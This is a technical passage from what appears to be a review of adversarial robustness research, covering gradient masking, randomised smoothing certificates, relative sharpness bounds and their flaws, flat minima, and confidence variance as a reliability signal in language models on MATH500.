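| Accuracy on examples made on an ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Average gradient norm | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Cosine between successive PGD gradients | About 0.8 | About −0.2 |

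The large advantage under PGD almost disappeared under the other attacks. The 55.8% under PGD was implausibly high, because the attack's $\ell_2$ limit of 7 allows a typical change of about 32/255 per input value. PGD and APGD probably had different perturbation limits, since the ordinary network did better under APGD than under PGD, but both networks faced the same attack in each row.

Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to both smaller gradients and unstable gradient directions. The unstable directions seem more important. The average gradient norms differ by only 10%, and each PGD step had a fixed length before projection, so a small gradient could not have shortened it. An unstable direction can make successive steps cancel. The adversarial examples made on the ordinary network showed that adversarial examples still existed nearby.

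Adding adversarial training to reinforcement learning gave a more lasting benefit. The combination had 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. Both used weak one-step perturbations of 3/255, so the combination may not have the same advantage over stronger adversarial training.

### Confidence under Gaussian noise

The variance of confidence has a simple connection to the gradient. Let $c(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts at $x$, let $h$ be its input gradient, and let $B$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. If $\eta$ is Gaussian noise that gives each input value an independent change with variance $\sigma^2$, then

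$$c(x+\eta) \approx c(x) + h^{\top}\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top}B\,\eta .$$

The variance follows in three steps:

1. The linear term adds up independent changes, each multiplied by one entry of $h$. Its variance is $\sigma^2\|h\|_2^2$.
2. Along the directions in which $B$ acts separately, the second-order term is a sum of squared Gaussian variables, each multiplied by half an eigenvalue. The square of a standard Gaussian variable has a variance of 2, so this term's variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^4$ times the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is $\|B\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm.
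3. The two terms are uncorrelated, because their product contains three Gaussian factors and averages to zero.

The result is

$$\mathrm{Var}[c(x+\eta)] \approx \sigma^2\|h\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^4\|B\|_F^2 .$$

This is exact for a quadratic function. For other functions, third derivatives can add another term proportional to $\sigma^4$ unless the gradient is zero. In *Beyond Confidence*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved the two leading cases for a language model. The variance is about $\sigma^2$ times the squared gradient norm where the gradient is nonzero, and about $\sigma^4/2$ times the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian where the gradient is zero. The same formula gives the variance of the loss if $h$ and $B$ are the loss's derivatives.

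Curvature contributes as much to the variance as the gradient does when $\sigma = \sqrt{2}\,\|h\|_2/\|B\|_F$. Suppose the gradient norm is 1.8 and $B$ has ten eigenvalues of 100 and no other nonzero eigenvalues. Its Frobenius norm is then about 316, and curvature contributes more than the gradient once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.008. Where the gradient is zero, as at the bottom of the valley in the previous table, all the variance comes from curvature.

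Low variance in confidence under random noise is weak evidence about the worst case. Suppose a two-class model is 90% confident about a CIFAR-10 image and the difference between its logits has a gradient norm of 20. The softmax multiplies this norm by $0.9 \times 0.1$, so the gradient norm of the confidence is 1.8. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ changes the confidence by only about 0.018. This noise typically has length $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 0.55. If the logits are linear, a perturbation of the same length against the gradient lowers their difference by 11 and reduces the probability of the originally predicted class from 0.9 to almost zero.

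Saturation can also lower the variance. With the same logit gradient but a confidence of 0.999, the standard deviation falls from 0.018 to 0.0002. Measuring the variance of the logit difference instead avoids this effect.

### What two-dimensional loss plots leave out

Researchers often illustrate the smoothness of the loss by plotting it over a plane through the image. The two axes are usually either two random directions or the direction of an attack and a random one. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) offers such a plot as evidence that its defence does not mask gradients. The defence places one of four small filters, chosen at random, in front of an ordinary ImageNet network. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so that an attack on one filter works less well on the others.

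For the plot, Guesmi and Shafique chose two perpendicular random directions of $\ell_2$ length 1 and moved up to 3/255 along each. They averaged the loss over 128 random draws of the filter. The loss surface was smooth and almost flat, with a total variation of 0.00004 to 0.00005.

We should expect the plot to be almost flat for two reasons. The first is its tiny scale. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a unit vector in a random direction changes a typical value by about 1/388. Moving 3/255 along that vector changes the value by less than a hundredth of a grey level. The corners of the plot are at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.017 from the image, whereas an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 can move the image by up to about 6.1.

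The other reason is that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Guesmi and Shafique measured a median gradient norm of 1.67 for a defended vision transformer. The typical slope in a random direction is then only about 0.0034, and a linear loss would vary by about 0.00016 over the whole square. The ordinary Swin-B that AutoAttack fooled on every image had an average gradient norm of 28.7, which would still give a variation of only about 0.003. Both surfaces would look flat on a scale where a loss of 0.693 matters. However, even with a norm of 1.67, the linear estimate of the loss increase from the worst perturbation of size 4/255 could be as high as 10.

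Guesmi and Shafique also compared the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss along random directions. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step size, which they took as a sign that the gradients were informative. But this is larger than the typical slope of 0.0034, so the check cannot confirm that the gradients are accurate.

Their attack results suggest that the main evaluation, which used 5 random draws of the filter per step, averaged the gradient over too few. At 4/255, the vision transformer's accuracy was 57.6% with 5 draws per step, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could compute the average exactly by running the image through all of them.

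In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) showed that regions missing from a typical random plane can be easy to reach when a search has a few dozen directions to combine. They took a random slice of the input space through a CIFAR-10 training image and used gradient descent to search it for a point that a ResNet would confidently assign to a chosen other class. Slices with very few dimensions usually contained no such point, but for every class, fewer than 72 of the 3,072 dimensions were enough for the search to reach a probability of 50%. The slices extended far beyond small perturbations, so the result does not measure adversarial robustness.

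Line plots have a similar weakness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. They moved an image in a random direction and plotted the distance between its map and a target map. The curves were about equally flat for networks whose maps differed in resistance to attack. Training that flattened the curves made the maps easier to manipulate.

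A plot of the loss around an input is more informative if one axis follows the direction of a successful attack and spans the full perturbation limit, because the plot can then show where the loss rises. But if the attack failed because of masked gradients, the plot follows the same unhelpful direction.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can support a guarantee if the classifier itself averages over it. In randomised smoothing, a base network classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise, and the smoothed classifier predicts the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard guarantee in 2019. If the top class has a vote share of $p$, with $p$ above one half, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

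$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed prediction. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radii are:

| Vote share of the top class | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |

The formula is derived from the worst case, the base classifier that loses votes fastest as the image moves. Among classifiers with the same vote share $p$ at the image, this is one with a flat boundary, when the image moves straight towards it. A proportion $p$ of the Gaussian noise falls on the image's side of the boundary, so the boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. When the image reaches it, the share is one half. Any other base classifier with the same initial share keeps at least half of the votes up to that distance,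 however rough its loss surface is.

The same argument limits how quickly the vote share can fall. After a perturbation of length $r$, the share is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the share is at least about 0.91 at a distance of 0.25. Averaging over noise gives this limit even when the original function can jump. CLEVER's score also relies on random samples but has no such guarantee.

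The true vote share is unknown and has to be estimated. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same class, the share is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.375. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the lower limit rises to 0.993 and the radius to 0.62. Because the guarantee relies on an estimate, it has a small chance of being wrong and requires many passes through the network for each image.

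The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's choice of class, so the base network may still change its prediction after a tiny perturbation of the clean image. The radius applies to $\ell_2$ perturbations and converts into a much smaller limit per pixel. A radius of 0.58 guarantees robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to about 2.7/255 on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Raising $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given vote share, but the extra noise makes images harder to classify and can lower the share.

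The certified class can be wrong. If 99% of the noisy copies of a dog receive the label "cat", the formula certifies "cat" within a radius of 0.58. The vote share also differs from the network's confidence. If the base network gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one being tested. Guesmi and Shafique quote certified accuracies on ImageNet of 56% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 3 for a ResNet-50 that combines smoothing with adversarial training. Their own defence was 65.1% and 27.5% accurate under PGD at the same radii. As they acknowledge, the two sets of figures are not equivalent, because only certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

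### Adding noise to adversarial examples

Predictions on adversarial examples are often less stable than those on ordinary images. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, used attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, which reduced accuracy to zero. Distorting the attacked images again, by adding Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise, reducing the number of colours or compressing the image, restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The size of this second distortion mattered much more than its type.

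They explained this instability with derivatives of the confidence. The largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian was on average about ten times higher at adversarial examples than at the original images. Strong curvature would also explain why noise restored so many labels. If the boundary were flat, Gaussian noise would return an adversarial example just beyond it to the correct side less than half of the time. A recovery rate well above one half therefore suggests that the wrong class occupies only a small part of the space around the example.

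However, this instability comes largely from how the attack works. An attack that minimises distance stops soon after crossing the boundary, where a small change can switch the prediction back. An attacker who expects noise can push the input further into the wrong class. Dziedzic and Krishnan did this by assuming strong Laplace noise and adapting the attack to it in a single step. Accuracy fell to between 3% and 47% across six kinds of distortion, and to zero when they allowed unlimited steps. A test that flags unstable predictions would therefore catch a minimal perturbation but miss a slightly larger one.

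### Confidence variance and correct answers in language models

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If unstable predictions are wrong more often than stable ones with the same confidence, confidence is a less reliable guide for some inputs than for others. Gu and colleagues tested this with five language models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

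They placed a short sequence of learned embeddings, called a prefix, before each problem. Eight times per problem, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the prefix and had the model write a full solution. They measured the confidence of each solution as the average log-probability of its tokens, and computed the variance of this confidence over the eight solutions. They then checked a separate solution written without noise.

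In every model, the half of the problems with lower variance had higher accuracy, by between 17.2 and 29.0 percentage points. Since stable answers also tend to be confident ones, Gu and colleagues then divided the problems into five groups by average confidence and compared low and high variance within each group. For this comparison, they used the accuracy of the noisy solutions. The middle column of the table gives the probability that a correct answer has a lower variance than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance:

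| Model | Probability of lower variance if correct | Accuracy gap at similar confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.668 | 5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.687 | 11.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.683 | 23.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.709 | 30.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.745 | 8.7 points |

The gap remained statistically significant in four of the five models. In those four, equally confident answers differed in reliability depending on how stable they were. This is evidence of uneven calibration, although the study did not measure calibration error directly. In the fifth model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, variance and average confidence had a rank correlation of −0.72, so variance added little information.

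The variance estimates are also noisy. If confidence were normally distributed, an estimate from eight samples would have a standard error of about half the true variance. More samples might sort the problems more accurately and show a stronger relationship.

The gradient norm explains only part of the variance in a language model's confidence. A small change to the prefix can alter one token and, as a result, the rest of the solution. The total variance is the average variance among solutions with the same text plus the variance caused by switching between texts. If a quarter of the noisy prefixes lead to a different solution whose average log-probability differs by 0.05, switching alone contributes about 0.00047. For comparison, the total variance averaged 0.00048 on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a prefix trained only to raise confidence. No derivative at the original prefix can predict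 such a switch, because the text stays the same until the token changes.

The noise also affected only the learned prefix, not the problem, so this stability does not show that an answer would stay the same if the question were reworded.

Gu and colleagues then trained the prefix for both high and stable confidence. Compared with training for high confidence alone, this raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.0% to 75.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 47.8% to 50.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are single runs on 500 problems, so the smaller gain in particular may be due to chance.

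Stable answers were still often wrong. With the prefix trained for confidence alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47.8% of the problems. Even if the more stable half of its answers were 29.0 points more accurate than the less stable half, the largest gap found in any model, accuracy on the more stable half would be only about 62%.

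## Flat regions where the model is confidently wrong

A flat minimum in the weight loss surface does not guarantee that a deep classifier is robust to input perturbations. Flatness depends heavily on the model's confidence, and a model can be confident in the wrong class. Some researchers have hoped that flatness would indicate robustness, reasoning that if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, small changes to the input should not raise it much either. This argument holds in a limited form for a linear layer.

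### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

A linear layer with weights $W$ turns the input $x$ into $Wx$. Perturbing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by $W\delta$. Adding the following matrix to the weights, with the input held fixed, has the same effect:

$$V = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2}, \qquad\text{because}\qquad Vx = W\delta .$$

Suppose that the weights are (2, −1) and the input is (3, 4), so the output is 2. Changing the input by (0.1, −0.2) raises the output to 2.4, and so does adding (0.048, 0.064) to the weights. Relative to the weights, the weight change is never larger than the input change is relative to the input:

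$$\frac{\|V\|_F}{\|W\|_F} \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

So if the loss at an image stays low for every weight change of up to 1% of the weights' norm, it also stays low for every input change of up to 1% of the image's norm. Studies of flat minima rarely test this condition, because they usually apply the same weight change to every image and average the loss over a dataset. An attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image, which corresponds to a separate weight change $V$. A weight change that ruins one prediction may hardly affect the average.

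In a deep network, the same reasoning applies to the first layer. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended a result by Ma and Ying that compares the gradients of the network's output $f$ with respect to the input and to the first-layer weights:

$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F .$$

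To derive it, let $J$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $Wx$. The weight gradient then has norm $\|J\|_F\|x\|_2$, and the input gradient is $JW$.

The factor $\|W\|_2/\|x\|_2$ can be very large. With a single weight of 100 and an input of 0.02, the factor is 5,000 and the output is 2. Raising the weight by 1% changes the output to 2.02, but lowering the input by 0.03 changes it to −1. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the factor varied so much between networks that input sensitivity fell as the bound rose, although sensitivity and sharpness still rose together.

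Their link between flatness and these gradients also assumes a squared loss and a near-perfect fit to the training data. With cross-entropy, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights vanishes as the loss approaches zero, so curvature cannot distinguish between minima that fit the training data almost perfectly.

### Relative sharpness

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, applied the argument to the last layer instead. They split a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features $\phi$, and a last layer, which turns the features into the logits $W\phi$. They then measured the curvature of the loss with respect to $W$. For one image, the trace of this Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ times $\sum_i \phi_i^2$. Multiplying by the squared norm of the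 weights gives the relative sharpness:

$$\kappa = \|W\|_F^2\;\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\;\sum_i \phi_i^2 .$$

The middle factor depends only on the predicted probabilities. It is 0.27 for the cat image with logits 4, 2 and 1, and 0.55 after the perturbation that moves the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1. It approaches zero as the confidence approaches 1, whichever class the model predicts. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a confident error can have the same relative sharpness as a confident correct prediction.

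Doubling the features and halving the weights leaves the relative sharpness $\kappa$ unchanged, so $\kappa$ avoids one of the usual problems with measuring flatness. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that it has another. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class adds the same amount to every logit, so the probabilities stay the same, but $\|W\|_F^2$ changes. On trained CIFAR-10 networks, such a shift multiplied $\kappa$ by 100 without changing the predictions beyond rounding error. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weight vector removes the problem.

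### The bound on the change in loss

Walter and colleagues used $\kappa$ to limit how far the loss can rise when an input moves by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $\epsilon$. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor $\Lambda$. The features then move by at most $\Lambda\epsilon$.
2. Assume that the feature vector has a norm of at least $r$. By the linear-layer argument, moving the features is equivalent to changing the last-layer weights by at most a fraction $\Lambda\epsilon/r$ of their norm.
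3. Expand the loss in the weights. This gives a gradient term, a curvature term that contains $\kappa$, and a remainder from the third derivatives.
4. Assume that the weights are at a minimum, and drop the gradient term.

For $K$ classes, $m$ features and inputs with a norm of at most 1, the result is

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \le \frac{\Lambda^2\epsilon^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{Km\Lambda^6\epsilon^3}{24r^3}.$$

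Walter and colleagues do not claim the bound is tight. With 10 classes, 512 features, $\Lambda = 10$ and $r = 1$, the remainder alone reaches 0.1 at a distance of about 0.0008. They state that the guaranteed distance grows in proportion to $\kappa^{-1/3}$ as sharpness falls, but solving the bound gives $\kappa^{-1/2}$ while the curvature term dominates and a fixed limit once the remainder dominates.

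Step 4 contains a more serious error. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel, but each can still be large. With cross-entropy and finite weights, the gradient of a single example is exactly zero only if its features are all zero.

Opazo gives a counterexample in which the only feature is the input itself. The training set contains the input 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best possible model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, so the weight gradients from the two examples with label 1 cancel the weight gradient from the example with label 0. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, but the bound allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than 1/200 of the actual rise.

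The missing gradient term also matters in trained networks. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, Opazo moved the features of 2,048 test images, each in the direction that raises its loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the features' norm, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term. At 0.1%, the gradient term was typically about 10 times larger than the curvature term.

Opazo's corrected bound restores the gradient. Let $g_\phi = W^{\top}(p - y)$ be the gradient of the true-label loss with respect to the features, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let $D$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. If the features move by $d$, then

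$$L(\phi+d) - L(\phi) \le \|g_\phi\|_2\,\|d\|_2 + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|_2^2 .$$

This holds for any trained weights, whether or not they are at a minimum. It guarantees robustness to changes in the input only if there is also a proven limit on how much the feature extractor can stretch distances, and such a limit is hard to prove for a deep network.

### Wider basins after rescaling

To test whether lower sharpness stabilises the loss, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors $s$ from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. They tracked the loss on images along the path of a weak $\ell_2$ attack, which took 25 steps of length 0.001 and left a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 90.33% accuracy. With a large factor, the loss stayed almost constant over a wider region around each image (which they call a basin), then rose abruptly at the region's edge.

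This is the effect of rescaling the logits, which leaves the decision boundary where it is. The table uses a two-class model and an image with a margin of 2 that falls linearly to zero. It gives the relative sharpness in units where $\|W\|_F^2\sum_i\phi_i^2 = 1$ at $s = 1$. The third column gives the distance at which the loss has risen by 0.1, as a share of the distance to the boundary:

| $s$ | Relative sharpness | Distance at which the loss has risen by 0.1 | Distance to the boundary |
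|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.029 | 49% | Unchanged |
| 1 | 0.21 | 32% | Unchanged |
| 2.5 | 0.083 | 56% | Unchanged |
| 10 | 0.0000004 | 89% | Unchanged |

The basin can widen only until it reaches the boundary. Relative sharpness also falls when $s$ is small, because the squared norm of the weights then shrinks faster than the uncertainty grows. So for this image, the smallest factor does not give the sharpest surface.

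The decisions stay the same only if the last layer has no bias terms or if the biases grow by the same factor. Suppose the weights contribute 2 and 1 to two logits and the biases add 0 and 1.5. The logits are 2 and 2.5, so the model predicts the second class. Multiplying only the weights by 10 gives 20 and 11.5, which changes the prediction to the first class. Walter and colleagues omit the biases from their derivation and describe scaling only the weights. Their scaling could therefore move the decision boundary slightly, because a large factor makes any biases relatively less important.

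A separate experiment with ten-step PGD at 8/255 supports the view that the boundary barely moved. As $s$ rose from 1 to 100, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on clean images. Yet adversarial examples made at $s = 1$ fooled the rescaled networks every time. Without biases, the networks classify every input the same way regardless of $s$, so this had to happen.

Walter and colleagues recognise this as gradient masking, but they argue that it happens because gradient-based attacks cannot succeed without curvature. But a linear loss has no curvature, and FGSM still finds its worst perturbation in one step. The more likely cause is that the softmax was so saturated that the computed gradients were zero or misleading.

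Within a single unscaled network, images with lower relative sharpness had wider basins, although the relation was weaker on CIFAR-100. A large margin could explain both the lower sharpness and the wider basins. It makes the prediction more confident, which lowers $\kappa$. It also puts the boundary further away if the logits change at similar rates around different images.

The measure was less informative when Walter and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet with an adversarially trained one. The robust network had basins about 20 times wider, but its curvature was similar or slightly higher (1.0 against 0.6). They attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

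### Sharpness along the path of an attack

Walter and colleagues then measured relative sharpness at each step of a PGD attack limited to 8/255. Sharpness quickly peaked and then fell to nearly zero, while the loss rose into the tens. They call the flat region at the end of the path the "uncanny valley". The pattern appeared in four network designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In a wide ResNet, it also appeared when they measured the sharpness of four earlier layers.

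This pattern follows from the formula. With two classes, $p(1-p)$ is largest at the decision boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5. It shrinks again as the attack continues past the boundary and the model becomes confident in the wrong class. With more classes, the peak need not fall exactly on the boundary. The factor is 0.5 in a two-way tie but 0.66 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where one class is ahead.

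A threshold on relative sharpness distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy in the wide ResNet. Clean images also have low sharpness, so the threshold probably works because PGD pushes confidence far beyond its usual level. An attacker could avoid detection by stopping once the confidence in the wrong class looks normal. Walter and colleagues call the test preliminary and did not try it against an attacker who knows about it.

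### The slope that remains

Walter and colleagues describe the region beyond the boundary as one where "gradients nearly vanish". That depends on whether the loss uses the true label or the class that the model currently predicts. The two losses are identical for a correct prediction and very different for a confident error. The table shows both for a two-class model as an attack lowers the margin. The slopes are the sizes of the derivatives with respect to the margin:

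| Margin | True-label loss | Its slope | Predicted-label loss | Its slope | Second derivative of either loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −20 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |

The second derivative of the loss vanishes on both sides of the boundary, so curvature-based measures are low in both places. When the model is confidently wrong, however, the true-label loss has a constant, nonzero slope, and only the predicted-label loss is flat.

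The input gradient could still be small if the logits barely respond to the input. But the attack results suggest that some slope remains, because the true-label loss could not have risen into the tens on a flat surface. The later plateau is weak evidence of a vanishing gradient, because an attack with steps of 2/255 can reach the 8/255 limit in four steps and then has little room to change the input further.

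The same distinction applies to the loss surface over the weights. The gradient of the true-label loss with respect to the last-layer weights is the outer product of $p - y$ and the features. For a confident error, $p - y$ has a norm of about 1.4, so changing the weights could reduce the loss quickly. Some second derivatives also remain nonzero. In a model whose margin is $w_2w_1x$, the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ approaches $-x$ for a confident error. Walter and colleagues claim that the entire Hessian collapses, but this requires the gradient to vanish too, as it does for a confident correct prediction.

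When a model is in use, nobody knows the true label, so we can only compute the loss surface for the predicted label. Low relative sharpness then means that a small enough change to the input would barely change the model's confidence, but it is not evidence that the prediction is right.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Flatness in weight space does accompany robustness in one setting. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied networks that were already undergoing adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They randomly perturbed each layer's weights by up to half of the layer's norm, made new adversarial examples for the perturbed weights, and recorded the average rise in the loss on those examples. A smaller rise means a flatter surface. The table gives some of their results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack and without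 early stopping:

| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Rise in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 1.21 |
| With label smoothing | 92.0% | 38.8% | 0.65 |
| With the Mish activation function | 94.7% | 40.2% | 1.56 |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 53.9% | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 56.9% | 45.7% | 0.35 |
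| With extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 0.32 |

Across all their models, this measure correlated at 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. A version that searched for the worst weight perturbation correlated at 0.54, although its results were more sensitive to the size of the perturbation.

The flattest network in the table was not the most robust, and the Mish network was more robust than the baseline despite its sharper minimum. Label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions, nearly halved the rise in loss but added only 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues explain that reducing an already high adversarial loss mostly makes wrong predictions less confident rather than correcting them.

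The measure used by Stutz and colleagues already includes an attack on the inputs. It helps explain why robustness on training images carries over to test images in some networks and not in others, but it does not support the original hypothesis about the ordinary loss. They warn that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track robustness. They also found no correlation between robustness and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Scaling up one network's weights reduced that eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 without changing its robustness.

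### Equal inputs, different weights

Yu and colleagues' plots gave an early reason to doubt the hypothesis, because their ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets had similar loss surfaces in weight space but very different ones in input space. In *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, Cicek and Soatto (2018) showed the reverse. They trained three networks to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points in the plane. Each had four hidden layers, with 1,000, 2,500 or 10,000 units per layer. Training penalised changes in the output under small input perturbations.

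All three networks learned the same decision boundary and gave almost identical output probabilities across the plane, so they were equally robust to input perturbations. Cicek and Soatto then changed the weights by gradient ascent on the training loss. The larger networks needed more steps before the loss rose visibly, so their loss surfaces appeared flatter in weight space.

The number of steps depends on the learning rate and on how each network spreads its computation over its weights, so it is not a scale-free measure of flatness. This doesn't affect the main conclusion that neither smoothness in weight space nor smoothness in input space implies the other, because networks with different weights can share the same input loss surface. Cicek and Soatto recommend training for both.

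### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known method for seeking flat minima. At each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation. The temporary weight change is the same for every image in a batch, whereas an attack on the inputs corresponds to a different weight change for each image. SAM might still improve adversarial robustness, and Walter and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which it did so without adversarial training.

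Such an improvement would not show that flatness caused it. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained using SAM, weight decay or data augmentation. They used several measures of sharpness, including relative flatness. The regularised networks often reached sharper minima, yet they tended to be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to average-case perturbations. The study did not focus on worst-case attacks, so it is weaker evidence about adversarial robustness.

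Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the sharper minima reflect more complex learned functions. In a simpler two-class task, they moved the classes closer together and found that networks could have sharper minima while still classifying new points perfectly.

Confidence may explain part of the result. An unregularised network can fit its training images with almost no loss, which drives $p(1-p)$ towards zero and makes the minimum look flat. Augmentation and weight decay usually keep the training loss higher, so the minimum looks less flat. Comparing networks at equal training loss would help separate this effect from a real difference in the learned functions.

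### Learning rates and input curvature

Training can also favour flat minima without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent with a larger learning rate cannot settle in sharper minima. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. With a curvature of 20, gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.05, but at 0.15 its distance from the minimum doubles at each step.

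Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, connected this effect to the input loss surface. They argue that, of two networks trained with different constant learning rates, the one with the larger rate should on average have a lower largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The result requires three assumptions:

- Training is close to convergence and stable.
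- The loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs, which excludes standard ReLU networks.
- A sum over the layers, which compares the size of each layer's input with the size of its weights and its sensitivity to the image, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The first layer's term in that sum is $\|x\|_2^2/\|W\|_2^2$, the inverse square of the factor in Chen and colleagues' bound. The last assumption therefore limits the main way that flat weights can occur with a steep response to the input. That assumption has to be checked for each network.

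A network with low input curvature could still have a large input gradient, because its loss could be steep and nearly linear. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the stability of saliency maps, which depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Testing whether larger learning rates also make predictions harder to change would require an attack such as AutoAttack.
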